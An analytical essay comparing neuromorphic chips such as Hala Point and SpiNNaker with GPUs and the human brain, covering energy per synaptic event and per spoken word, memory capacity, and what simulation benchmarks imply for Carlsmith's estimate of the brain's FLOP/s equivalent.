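Hala Point, a microwave-sized machine, can process 380 trillion synapses per second, which is within the human brain's range of 70 to 700 trillion, but it uses 130 times as much power. The brain also has about 800 to 8,000 times as many synapses, so to reach that rate Hala Point would have to use each of its synapses about 3,000 times per second, compared with 0.7 times in the brain.

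Storing as many synapses as the brain has would take about 800 to 8,000 Hala Points, which would draw 2 to 20 MW at full power. Even if each chip drew only half a watt, as Loihi 2 does on networks with very little activity, the total would be about 0.45 to 4.5 MW. Memory is therefore a much greater obstacle than the rate of events.

### What the systems have been used for

These machines have so far done more modest work than their size suggests. Intel's main published result for Hala Point is an efficiency of 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on a conventional deep network. The network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons and processed random noise, so the test measured throughput but did no useful task. Intel also removed 90% of the weights and kept only about 10% of the neurons active. At two operations per synapse, 380 trillion synapses per second would allow 760 trillion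 operations per second. The headline rate of 20 quadrillion is over 25 times that, so it probably includes operations that the sparse network skipped.

Sandia planned to use Hala Point for problems in device physics, computer architecture and computer science. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, the lead researcher, Craig Vineyard, says he hopes the machine will be the start of large-scale neuromorphic computing. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025), the purpose of Braunfels is to explore how such machines could support nuclear deterrence work. The Texas system is part of a project to give more researchers access to neuromorphic hardware.

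SpiNNaker has the longest record in neuroscience. The cortical model that van Albada and colleagues ran on it in 2018 had 300 million synapses, which made it the largest network anyone had simulated on the hardware until then. It used 217 chips, less than half a percent of those in the million-core machine.

Darwin Monkey has run a brain-inspired version of the DeepSeek language model, which performed logical reasoning, wrote text and solved mathematical problems. Its team has also simulated the brains of a worm, a zebrafish, a mouse and a macaque. Liu and Lu (2025) call these simulations preliminary in *神经拟态类脑计算机“悟空”问世*, a report in the newspaper Guangming Daily. The simulations can't follow the real wiring of the larger brains because nobody has mapped it. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* quotes a 2025 prediction that a complete map of a mouse brain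 could be 5 to 10 years away.

### Why neuron counts mislead

Makers often compare their machines with animals. Intel likens Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but says the machine is not intended for modelling brains. Liu and Lu write that Darwin Monkey's neuron count approaches that of a macaque. That comparison is generous even by neuron count alone. According to Science, the macaque brain has about 13 billion cells, including the glial cells that support neurons. If half of those cells are neurons, Darwin Monkey has about a third as many neurons as a macaque.

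Connections are a bigger problem. At the cortical model's 3,880 synapses per neuron, Hala Point's 128 billion synapses would be enough for only 33 million neurons, about 3% of its stated neuron capacity, and Darwin Monkey's for about 26 million. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, which describes a much smaller simulation, also suggests that storing and routing connections may limit such simulations more than the number of simulated parts of neurons does.

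The number of neurons a machine can hold also depends on how accurately it simulates them. A SpiNNaker chip can hold about 16,000 simple neurons with a time step of 1 millisecond. The real-time cortical simulation used a time step of 0.1 milliseconds and realistic connections, and fitted only about 240 neurons on each chip. At that density, the million-core machine would hold around 13 million.

A biological neuron is also more complicated than the units on these chips. Olin-Ammentorp describes how dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, combine signals non-linearly before they reach the cell body. Genetic studies have found thousands of subtypes of neuron in the human brain, while most artificial networks use only a few types of unit.

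Even a machine with as many neurons as the brain, all of them accurate, would not necessarily be able to do anything useful. A network's abilities depend on its connections and weights, so a billion neurons with random weights are no more useful than a computer with a large, empty memory. The language model adapted for Loihi 2 can write text with only 370 million parameters, whereas Hala Point's noise test used about 30 million neurons and performed no comparable task.

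### Energy per spoken word

Comparing outputs avoids having to decide what counts as a neuron or an event. Brains and AI are usually compared by power, but power alone doesn't show which uses less energy for the same work, because AI's computing infrastructure serves many people at once. *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, 2026), for example, compares the brain's 20 watts with the vast infrastructure that AI can require.

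Olin-Ammentorp compares energy per word instead. A person speaking at 200 words per minute, about the median, uses 6 J per word, and the usual range of 100 to 300 words per minute gives 12 J to 4 J. Language models process about two tokens per word, so a model that uses less than 3 J per token uses less energy per word than a median speaker. Olin-Ammentorp used public measurements of 12 language models running on recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than people.

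The result depends on batching. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To generate a token for a single user, an H100 must read all 70 gigabytes from its main memory, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.3 terabytes per second. At 700 watts, that is about 15 J per token, or 30 J per word, which is five times the human figure. If five users share each reading of the parameters, the energy falls to about 6 J per word, and with 16 users to about 2 J. These figures leave out the extra energy each user's token needs, but they show that a modest batch is enough to reverse the result.

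With a smaller model, the energy per word can be below the human figure even without batching. The H100 that IBM's researchers compared with NorthPole used about 3.4 J per word to run a 3-billion-parameter model with one sequence, and 0.4 J with 16.

The larger language models depend on batching to keep their energy per word low. Olin-Ammentorp therefore treats this low energy use as an advantage in data centres, where many requests arrive at once, and not as evidence that language models would be equally efficient in a robot.

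### Are the words equally good?

Energy per word measures efficiency only if the words are of similar value. A 3-billion-parameter model is much less capable than the largest models, which can have more than a trillion parameters. A trillion-parameter model that used all its weights for every token would need about 14 times as much energy per word for a single user as the 70-billion-parameter model. It would need a batch of around 70 to reach 6 J per word. Models that generate long hidden reasoning before they answer also use more energy for each word the user sees.

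However, ordinary speech is a favourable test for people, because they speak much faster than they can do careful intellectual work. A writer who produces 1,000 finished words in an eight-hour day uses 576 J of brain energy per word, almost 100 times the figure for speech. A language model could generate and discard a lot of reasoning and still use less energy per finished word. So a comparison that took quality into account could favour either side, depending on the task and the model.

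Olin-Ammentorp attributes the brain's whole 20 watts to speech because a person can't switch off the brain's other functions while talking. That is reasonable for measuring the energy used when a person does the job, but it overstates the energy that language itself requires. If language accounted for 7% of the brain's energy, it would use 0.42 J per word, the same as the H100 running the small model with 16 sequences. Nobody can reliably separate out language's share, since understanding a conversation also draws on memory, hearing and knowledge of the world.

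### Adding the energy for learning

To compare human learning with training a language model, Olin-Ammentorp uses the power of the whole body, about 100 watts, because the body gathers the experience from which the brain learns. Over 25 years, this comes to about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Training larger models can take thousands of megawatt-hours. People also learn continuously and can use a new fact immediately, without retraining.

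Per word, though, training can take less energy for a model than for a person, because operators can copy a trained model, while each person has to learn everything individually. Suppose someone speaks 10,000 words a day for 50 years after that 25-year education, or about 180 million words in all. Spreading the 22 megawatt-hours over those words adds about 430 J to each, or about 90 J if only the brain's 20 watts counts. If a model trained with the same 22 megawatt-hours produced a trillion words, its training would add only 0.08 J to each.

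If a large model took a billion watt-hours to train, training would add 3.6 J per word over the same trillion words, which is significant compared with the brain's 6 J. The figure would be lower for a heavily used model and much higher for one that developers replaced after a few months of light use. A human education also teaches a person to walk, recognise faces and handle tools, so attributing all of its energy to speech overstates the human energy use per word.

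### How much the synapses store

The brain has far more memory than any single AI chip. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits, an estimate of how much information the size of a synapse can encode:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 59 to 590 terabytes

The largest of the 170 AI accelerators in his survey stores 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. Just holding the full amount of data would take about 740 to 7,400 H100s, which would draw 0.5 to 5 MW at full power.

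The 4.7-bit estimate counts only the information in the size of the dendritic spine, the small bump on which a synapse sits. A synapse's state also includes its probability of releasing transmitter and its local chemistry, which would add information. But the estimate is of storage capacity, and the brain may use much of that capacity redundantly. It therefore can't show how many parameters a computer would need to match what a person knows.

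A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 70 gigabytes, and a GPU running it still spends much of its energy moving those bytes. The brain's estimated storage is 800 to 8,000 times larger, yet the brain never has to move its synapses to a processor.

### Losing per event, winning per word

A GPU uses more energy per operation than the brain, but it can use less per word because a language model performs far fewer operations. At 200 words per minute, the brain handles 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events in the 0.3 seconds each word takes. A language model performs roughly one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) per parameter for each token, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion MACs per word.

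| | Brain | 3-billion-parameter model on an H100, 16 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per word | 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ events | 6 × 10⁹ MACs |
| Energy per operation | 29–290 fJ | 70 pJ |
| Energy per word | 6 J | 0.42 J |

The GPU uses about 240 to 2,400 times more energy per operation than the brain, but performs 3,500 to 35,000 times fewer operations per word, so it uses about 14 times less energy per word. The GPU figure of 70 pJ per operation includes fetching the weights, and is probably somewhat high because it assumes the GPU runs at full power throughout.

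A MAC and a synaptic event are not equivalent, and many of the brain's events have nothing to do with speech. But the table shows why estimates based on energy per event and energy per word can lead to opposite conclusions. Scaling up a machine's energy per event assumes the machine must reproduce every event in the brain. A language model instead produces text with its own algorithm, which does only what text requires, in large, regular calculations that suit a GPU.

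A GPU uses far more energy than the brain when it has to compute the way the brain does. At 74 nJ per synaptic event, an RTX 4090 would use 1.6 to 16 million joules to simulate the brain for the 0.3 seconds it takes to say one word.

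## What the results mean for the brain's FLOP/s equivalent

People who forecast AI progress often want a single number for the brain's computing power in FLOP/s, the unit chip makers use. The most detailed attempt to find one is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%.

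Neuromorphic research can test part of this estimate. Researchers have run brain-like networks on real machines, so they know roughly how much arithmetic the networks need and how much hardware they used to do it.

### How Carlsmith arrives at 10¹⁵

His main method counts synaptic events and gives each one a budget of arithmetic:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike = FLOP/s

Multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The firing rate is estimated mainly from the brain's energy budget. Carlsmith relies on an analysis by Peter Lennie, in which an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. That limit is not firm, since Ostrau and colleagues fitted 4 spikes per second into a budget of 21.5 watts.

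The low budget of 1 FLOP assumes that a spike simply adds the synapse's weight to the membrane potential. The high budget of 100 FLOPs covers the 40 that engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows for the gradual rise and fall of a synapse's effect, and leaves room for details that nobody has identified yet. Carlsmith adds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for deciding when neurons fire, and a similar amount for learning. He acknowledges that he rounded aggressively and did not choose these ranges independently, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

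The method assumes that a synapse needs no arithmetic between spikes. If each synapse needed even one FLOP every millisecond, the total would be 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The neuromorphic evidence directly supports this assumption, because simulators of the cortical microcircuit skip silent synapses and still reproduce the reference activity. The evidence also fits his guess that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* reports accurate results with 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit ones, and the model's statistics barely depend on individual weights. But the synapses in that model are fixed, and synapses that learn might also need updating between spikes.

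The choice of estimate also determines how efficient the brain looks, so a claim about its FLOP/s per watt depends mostly on what the estimate counts. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses 20 fJ per FLOP, about 35 times less than an Nvidia H100 at its peak rate. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, it would use nearly three times as much energy per FLOP as the H100, and at 10¹⁷, about 3,500 times less.

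### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith identifies four things that people might mean by the brain's FLOP/s equivalent, and he does not present 10¹⁵ as the single equivalent. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge at the same spot, but no particular number of bricks is equivalent to the steel one.

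One meaning of the brain's FLOP/s equivalent is the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. Spiking chips provide little evidence about this, because the method need not use spikes. Yan and colleagues' comparison of matched spiking and conventional networks does suggest that a synaptic event has no special power that ordinary arithmetic lacks, since a conventional network with a few bits per signal was about as accurate as its spiking counterpart. Language models provide better evidence. A model with a trillion weights that used all of them for every token would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to write 100 tokens per second, which is far faster than anyone speaks. That is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though it excludes the computation for looking back over earlier text. But this estimate covers only what such models can do, and the brain also controls a body and learns continuously.

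Another meaning adds findability, the condition that people could create the system through training or engineering. Training a model takes much more computation than using it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify an image and took about 10¹⁹ to train. For training, the neuromorphic record favours conventional hardware. None of the published task tests involved training a large model on a spiking chip, and many of the larger spiking networks began as conventional networks.

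A third approach compares the brain's specifications with those of an engineered computer, and the answer depends on which specification one uses. Carlsmith compares the brain with Nvidia's V100, a GPU he rates at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. His communication estimates are rough and unchecked, and come from Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project. The last column below scales the V100's rating by the ratio from each comparison, counting one byte per synapse.

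| Compared by | V100 | Brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10¹¹ bytes/s | 10⁹ bytes/s | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Short-distance communication | 10¹² bytes/s | 10¹¹ bytes/s | 10¹³ |
| Memory | 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ bytes | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ |

The results differ by up to seven orders of magnitude. Comparisons of a neuromorphic machine's size with the brain's also depend on the specification used. Intel's Hala Point can process as many synaptic events per second as a human brain, but it can hold less than a hundredth as many synapses.

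The remaining meaning requires the machine to work in a brain-like way. The FLOP/s it needs then depend on how closely it has to copy the brain. Carlsmith cites estimates from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for a model of individual molecules. The cortical benchmark is most useful here because it fixes the level of detail in advance, with simple neurons, individual synapses and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

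### How much GPU stands behind each synaptic event

Nvidia's RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Running the cortical microcircuit, it handles about 3.5 billion synaptic events per second. Dividing one by the other gives

(8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) / (3.5 × 10⁹ events/s) ≈ 23,000 FLOPs of capacity per event

Estimates usually allow 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. The gap is even larger in an older result, in which the V100 ran the same model at a little over half of biological speed, or about 0.52 billion events per second. At Carlsmith's rating of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the chip had a capacity of about 190,000 FLOPs per event, though his rating applies to its specialised matrix circuits, which are of little use for running this model.

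Simulating the microcircuit's 300 million synapses in real time takes about 27% of an RTX 4090's capacity, or 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The brain has between 330,000 and 3.3 million times as many synapses. At the same capacity per synapse, a real-time simulation of the whole brain would take 7 × 10¹⁸ to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 90,000 to 900,000 of these GPUs. The lower figure is about 7,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers probably enough.

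This scaling is crude, and the result could be too high or too low. The model's neurons fire 3.2 times per second on average, compared with 0.7 for the brain in Olin-Ammentorp's figures, so scaling by events instead of synapses lowers the result four- to fivefold. But the benchmark ran on a single GPU, so neither version includes the network needed to carry spikes between GPUs, which would raise the result.

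### Almost none of that capacity does arithmetic

The GPU does not perform 23,000 FLOPs for each event. The size of the model and the number of FLOPs in one neuron update are enough to estimate how many it performs. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, Carlsmith uses the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's figure of 5 to 13 FLOPs per update.

| For one second of model time | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Adding 0.96 billion weights | 1 billion |
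| Updating 77,169 neurons 10,000 times | 4–10 billion |
| What the RTX 4090 could perform during the run | 22,000 billion |

The model therefore needs about 5 to 11 FLOPs per event, which is well inside the budget of 1 to 100. The GPU uses between 0.02% and 0.05% of its rated capacity. Generating random background spikes adds some work, but total use is probably still well below 1%.

Small time steps account for part of the waste. At the speed the RTX 4090 reached, each step takes about 27 microseconds, long enough for 2.2 billion FLOPs. But a step contains only about 96,000 synaptic events and at most a million FLOPs of neuron updates, and the GPU can't begin the next step until it has finished this one. According to Senk and colleagues, the simulation software GeNN also starts four small programs in every step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to launch on the Nvidia machine where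 researchers measured the delay. At that rate, launching would take at least 10 of the 27 microseconds and keep the real-time factor at about 0.1 or above, even on a GPU with infinitely fast arithmetic.

Memory accounts for much of the rest. At seven bytes per synapse, the weights, delays and targets for one step take up about 0.7 megabytes, which a modern GPU could read in roughly a microsecond if they were stored next to each other. Because they are scattered across memory, conventional processors spend most of a run waiting for data.

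The work is also spread very thinly across threads (streams of instructions, several of which run on each core). *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* describes Graphcore IPU runs in which threads handle an average of only 2.7 synaptic events per step. The busiest thread handles at least five times as many, and the others have to wait for it.

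SpiNNaker is an even clearer example of how little the FLOP/s rating means for this job. Its cores have no floating-point circuits, so its hardware offers no FLOP/s, yet it ran the microcircuit in real time with whole-number arithmetic.

### Does the gap count against the estimate?

Carlsmith has a good reply, because his report explicitly assumes that memory, bandwidth and every other resource are plentiful enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, which was not true in the benchmark. He also warns readers not to conclude from his figures that any particular computer could match the brain. Under his assumption, the number to compare with his budget is 5 to 11 FLOPs per event, and the benchmark supports him.

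For a whole brain of 86 billion simple neurons, simulated in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the same arithmetic gives 4 × 10¹⁵ to 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for neuron updates and at most 7 × 10¹⁴ for synaptic events. With steps of 1 millisecond, the total falls to between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵, very close to Carlsmith's central figure. In this kind of model, the time step therefore matters more than the number of synapses. The calculation also assumes that neurons are simple. Carlsmith discusses a study in which it took a seven-layer artificial network, at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, to reproduce a detailed model of one cortical neuron. At that rate the brain would need 10²¹ FLOP/s. He gives this estimate little weight, partly because smaller networks might be enough.

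He also replies that a machine can match the brain's abilities without simulating neurons. The V100, for example, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock speed of about a billion cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The true figure is 200,000 times lower. Simulations of old processors have a similar overhead. One project simulated each transistor of the 6502, a simple processor that ran at about a million cycles per second. The simulation ran at a thousand cycles per second on a computer a thousand times faster than the original, so it was about a million times less efficient.

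The brain may contain similar slack. In one study that Carlsmith cites, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied in only about ten independent ways. If the rest of the activity is redundancy or protection against noise, counting synaptic events overstates how much computation the brain's tasks require. The analogy is suggestive, but nobody knows the right level of description for the brain the way engineers know it for the V100. A brain model that is too simple could fail to work at all.

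The assumption of plentiful memory is harder to defend. *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* contains interview notes from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind the report. In them, Marblestone agrees that it makes sense to ask how many FLOP/s would run a model that does what the brain does. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike at each synapse, and he would find it very strange if the number were in the thousands. But he also suggests that much of the brain's hardware might be devoted to storing and looking up memories. If so, an estimate that assumes plentiful memory could leave out much of what the brain is built to do.

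Marblestone adds that the brain keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place, whereas a conventional computer may need many extra operations to locate, address and update each value. SpiNNaker2 shows roughly how large this overhead is, since it takes about 25 clock cycles to process a synaptic event that requires little more than a single addition. On a GPU, the same addition leaves far more capacity idle.

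These positions are compatible. The benchmark supports the estimate as a count of arithmetic operations, and Marblestone's point explains why that count is a poor guide to the hardware needed. For a brain-like simulation on today's GPUs, the count and the required hardware capacity differ by a factor of several thousand.

### What the number is good for

Researchers still use such figures, usually with a warning. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a benchmark to estimate how many digital minds future hardware could support. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, but calls it a deliberately rough yardstick and says that a computer of that speed would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. Hardware with a total of 10²² FLOP/s would run ten million brains by the first figure and one million by the second. If each brain needed as much GPU capacity per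 synapse as the cortical benchmark, the same hardware would run about 140 to 1,400 brains.

Differences of this size shift forecasts by years. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the growth of peak FLOP/s at about threefold every two years. At that rate, going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ would take about 17 years, as would going from 10¹⁵ to the lower GPU-based figure, give or take a year. But peak FLOP/s may be the wrong trend to use for simulations, because memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold every two years and the bandwidth of links between chips only 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates would multiply peak FLOP/s by about 240, memory bandwidth by about 10 and link bandwidth by about 5. A forecast based on FLOP/s alone would then increasingly overestimate what brain simulations could achieve.

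Some writers on AI forecasting go further, arguing from the physics of computing that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency for a machine that has to store so much, tolerate noise and send signals along physical wires. If so, hardware would become more brain-like as it became more efficient. Any AI that matched the brain using a similar amount of energy would, like the brain, have to store data where it is processed, move little of it and use slow parallel circuits.

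The part about memory is well supported. If a conventional machine fetched an 8-bit weight from main memory for each of the brain's 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, the fetching alone would take 2.8 to 28 kilowatts at 5 pJ per bit. That is 140 to 1,400 times the power of the whole brain, and batching would not reduce it for a machine running a single mind.

The claim that the brain is near its limits is less secure. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, 0.69 kT, where kT is a natural unit of heat energy at a given temperature. Carlsmith puts a typical cortical spike at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, and cites an estimate of 10⁵ to 10⁸ kT for each bit of information that synapses and cells take in. Defenders of the argument can reasonably answer that the theoretical minimum is useless in practice, since a reliable signal has to stand out from noise and cross some distance, but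 then the conclusion depends on which practical constraints one accepts. Spiking chips can't settle the question, because they use far too much more energy than the brain to test its limits.

Even if the brain were as efficient as possible, AI would not have to resemble it. Different designs may be equally efficient, and energy matters less to an AI company than it did in evolution. A machine that drew 2 kilowatts, a hundred times the brain's power, would use about $1,750 of electricity per year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is far less than a salary. AI hardware can also resemble the brain in some ways but not others. NorthPole and the Graphcore IPUs benefited from brain-like local memory without using any spiking circuits.

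Olin-Ammentorp shares the emphasis on memory but doubts that operation counts matter much. Chip companies are reducing the energy that multiplications use, and if current trends continue, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic event within about a decade. He thinks researchers should instead copy the brain's dense memory and its way of learning. Fast on-chip memory needs six transistors per bit, and its cells have hardly shrunk in recent manufacturing generations. Even a processor the size of a silicon wafer holds only about a hundred gigabytes, less than a five-hundredth of his lowest estimate of the brain's memory capacity.

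Flash memory is one possible solution because manufacturers can stack it in many layers. It wears out after a limited number of rewrites, so Olin-Ammentorp suggests using it for long-term knowledge that rarely changes and keeping more durable memory for recent experience. He is cautious about analog computing inside memory because converting signals between analog and digital form can cancel the efficiency gains. He also accepts that continuous learning is sometimes undesirable, since malicious users of a public chatbot could exploit it to undo the model's safety training.

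The most capable AI systems today run on GPUs and similar accelerators. This is evidence against the view that advanced AI needs brain-like hardware, because these systems became capable without it and without matching the brain's low energy use. It is weaker evidence against the view that the need for efficiency will eventually make hardware more brain-like, since companies have so far been willing to pay for the extra power.

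The success of GPUs gives some support to forecasts based on FLOP/s. Large neural networks consist mostly of big, regular matrix multiplications, which use a much larger share of a GPU's rated capacity than spiking simulations do. FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable measure of hardware for this kind of AI, even though it is a bad one for simulating a cortex. It is still no better as a measure of the brain. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that existing computers already covered the range of FLOP/s he found most plausible for matching the brain, so on his figures what was missing was the software and the computation to train it.

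Olin-Ammentorp's position fits today's AI fairly well, because he limits it to work outside data centres. He calls GPUs the gold standard for training and running models in data centres. His case concerns robots and other machines that have to respond to and learn from a single stream of events on limited power, so the success of chatbots is not evidence against it.

### Would spiking chips have done better with more investment?

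Supporters of neuromorphic computing can object that the comparison is unfair. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day, and not because it is the best idea. Olin-Ammentorp applies the term to neural networks on GPUs. The internet had supplied huge amounts of text, and the standard training method ran well on parallel chips that already existed, so language models could learn from that text in years rather than millennia. Chips for spiking networks, by contrast, often came from older factories and had less mature software, so their results may understate what the brain's style of computing can do.

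The objection about manufacturing is reasonable, since SpiNNaker's design would probably beat GPUs of the same generation on the cortical benchmark. But its lead would probably be small, and Loihi 2, which is made with a modern process, did not have a large advantage over a small Nvidia computer at generating text.

Better software alone let SpiNNaker simulate the microcircuit in real time, so early results on new hardware can mislead. But better programs for GPUs and CPUs would also shrink several of the largest ratios in favour of spiking chips. Senk and colleagues find it hard to separate the effects of software and hardware on the progress of conventional machines, because each new result usually combined newer simulation software with newer hardware.

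The effect of investment is the hardest part to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if the money had been spent differently over the past thirty years. Much of the spending on GPUs was unrelated to spiking networks, but simulations of those networks still benefited from it. Some obstacles would remain no matter how much companies spent on present designs. On-chip memory takes up the same area in a spiking chip as in any other, and a data centre with thousands of users will always have inputs to batch.

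The lottery also has little bearing on the brain's FLOP/s equivalent. A better-funded spiking chip might process events with far less idle hardware than a GPU, but the arithmetic in each event would stay the same. Such a chip would strengthen the case that the 23,000 FLOPs of capacity reflect how GPUs work, but it wouldn't make the budget of 1 to 100 FLOPs any more or less plausible.

SpiNNaker2 could test the objection more fairly. If it used close to the forecast 60 nJ per event on the full microcircuit, compared with 470 nJ for the V100, which is made on a newer process, that would be good evidence that older manufacturing had offset the advantages of the first chip's design. A result near 500 nJ, little better than the first chip's, would suggest that older manufacturing was not the main reason the first chip used so much energy.
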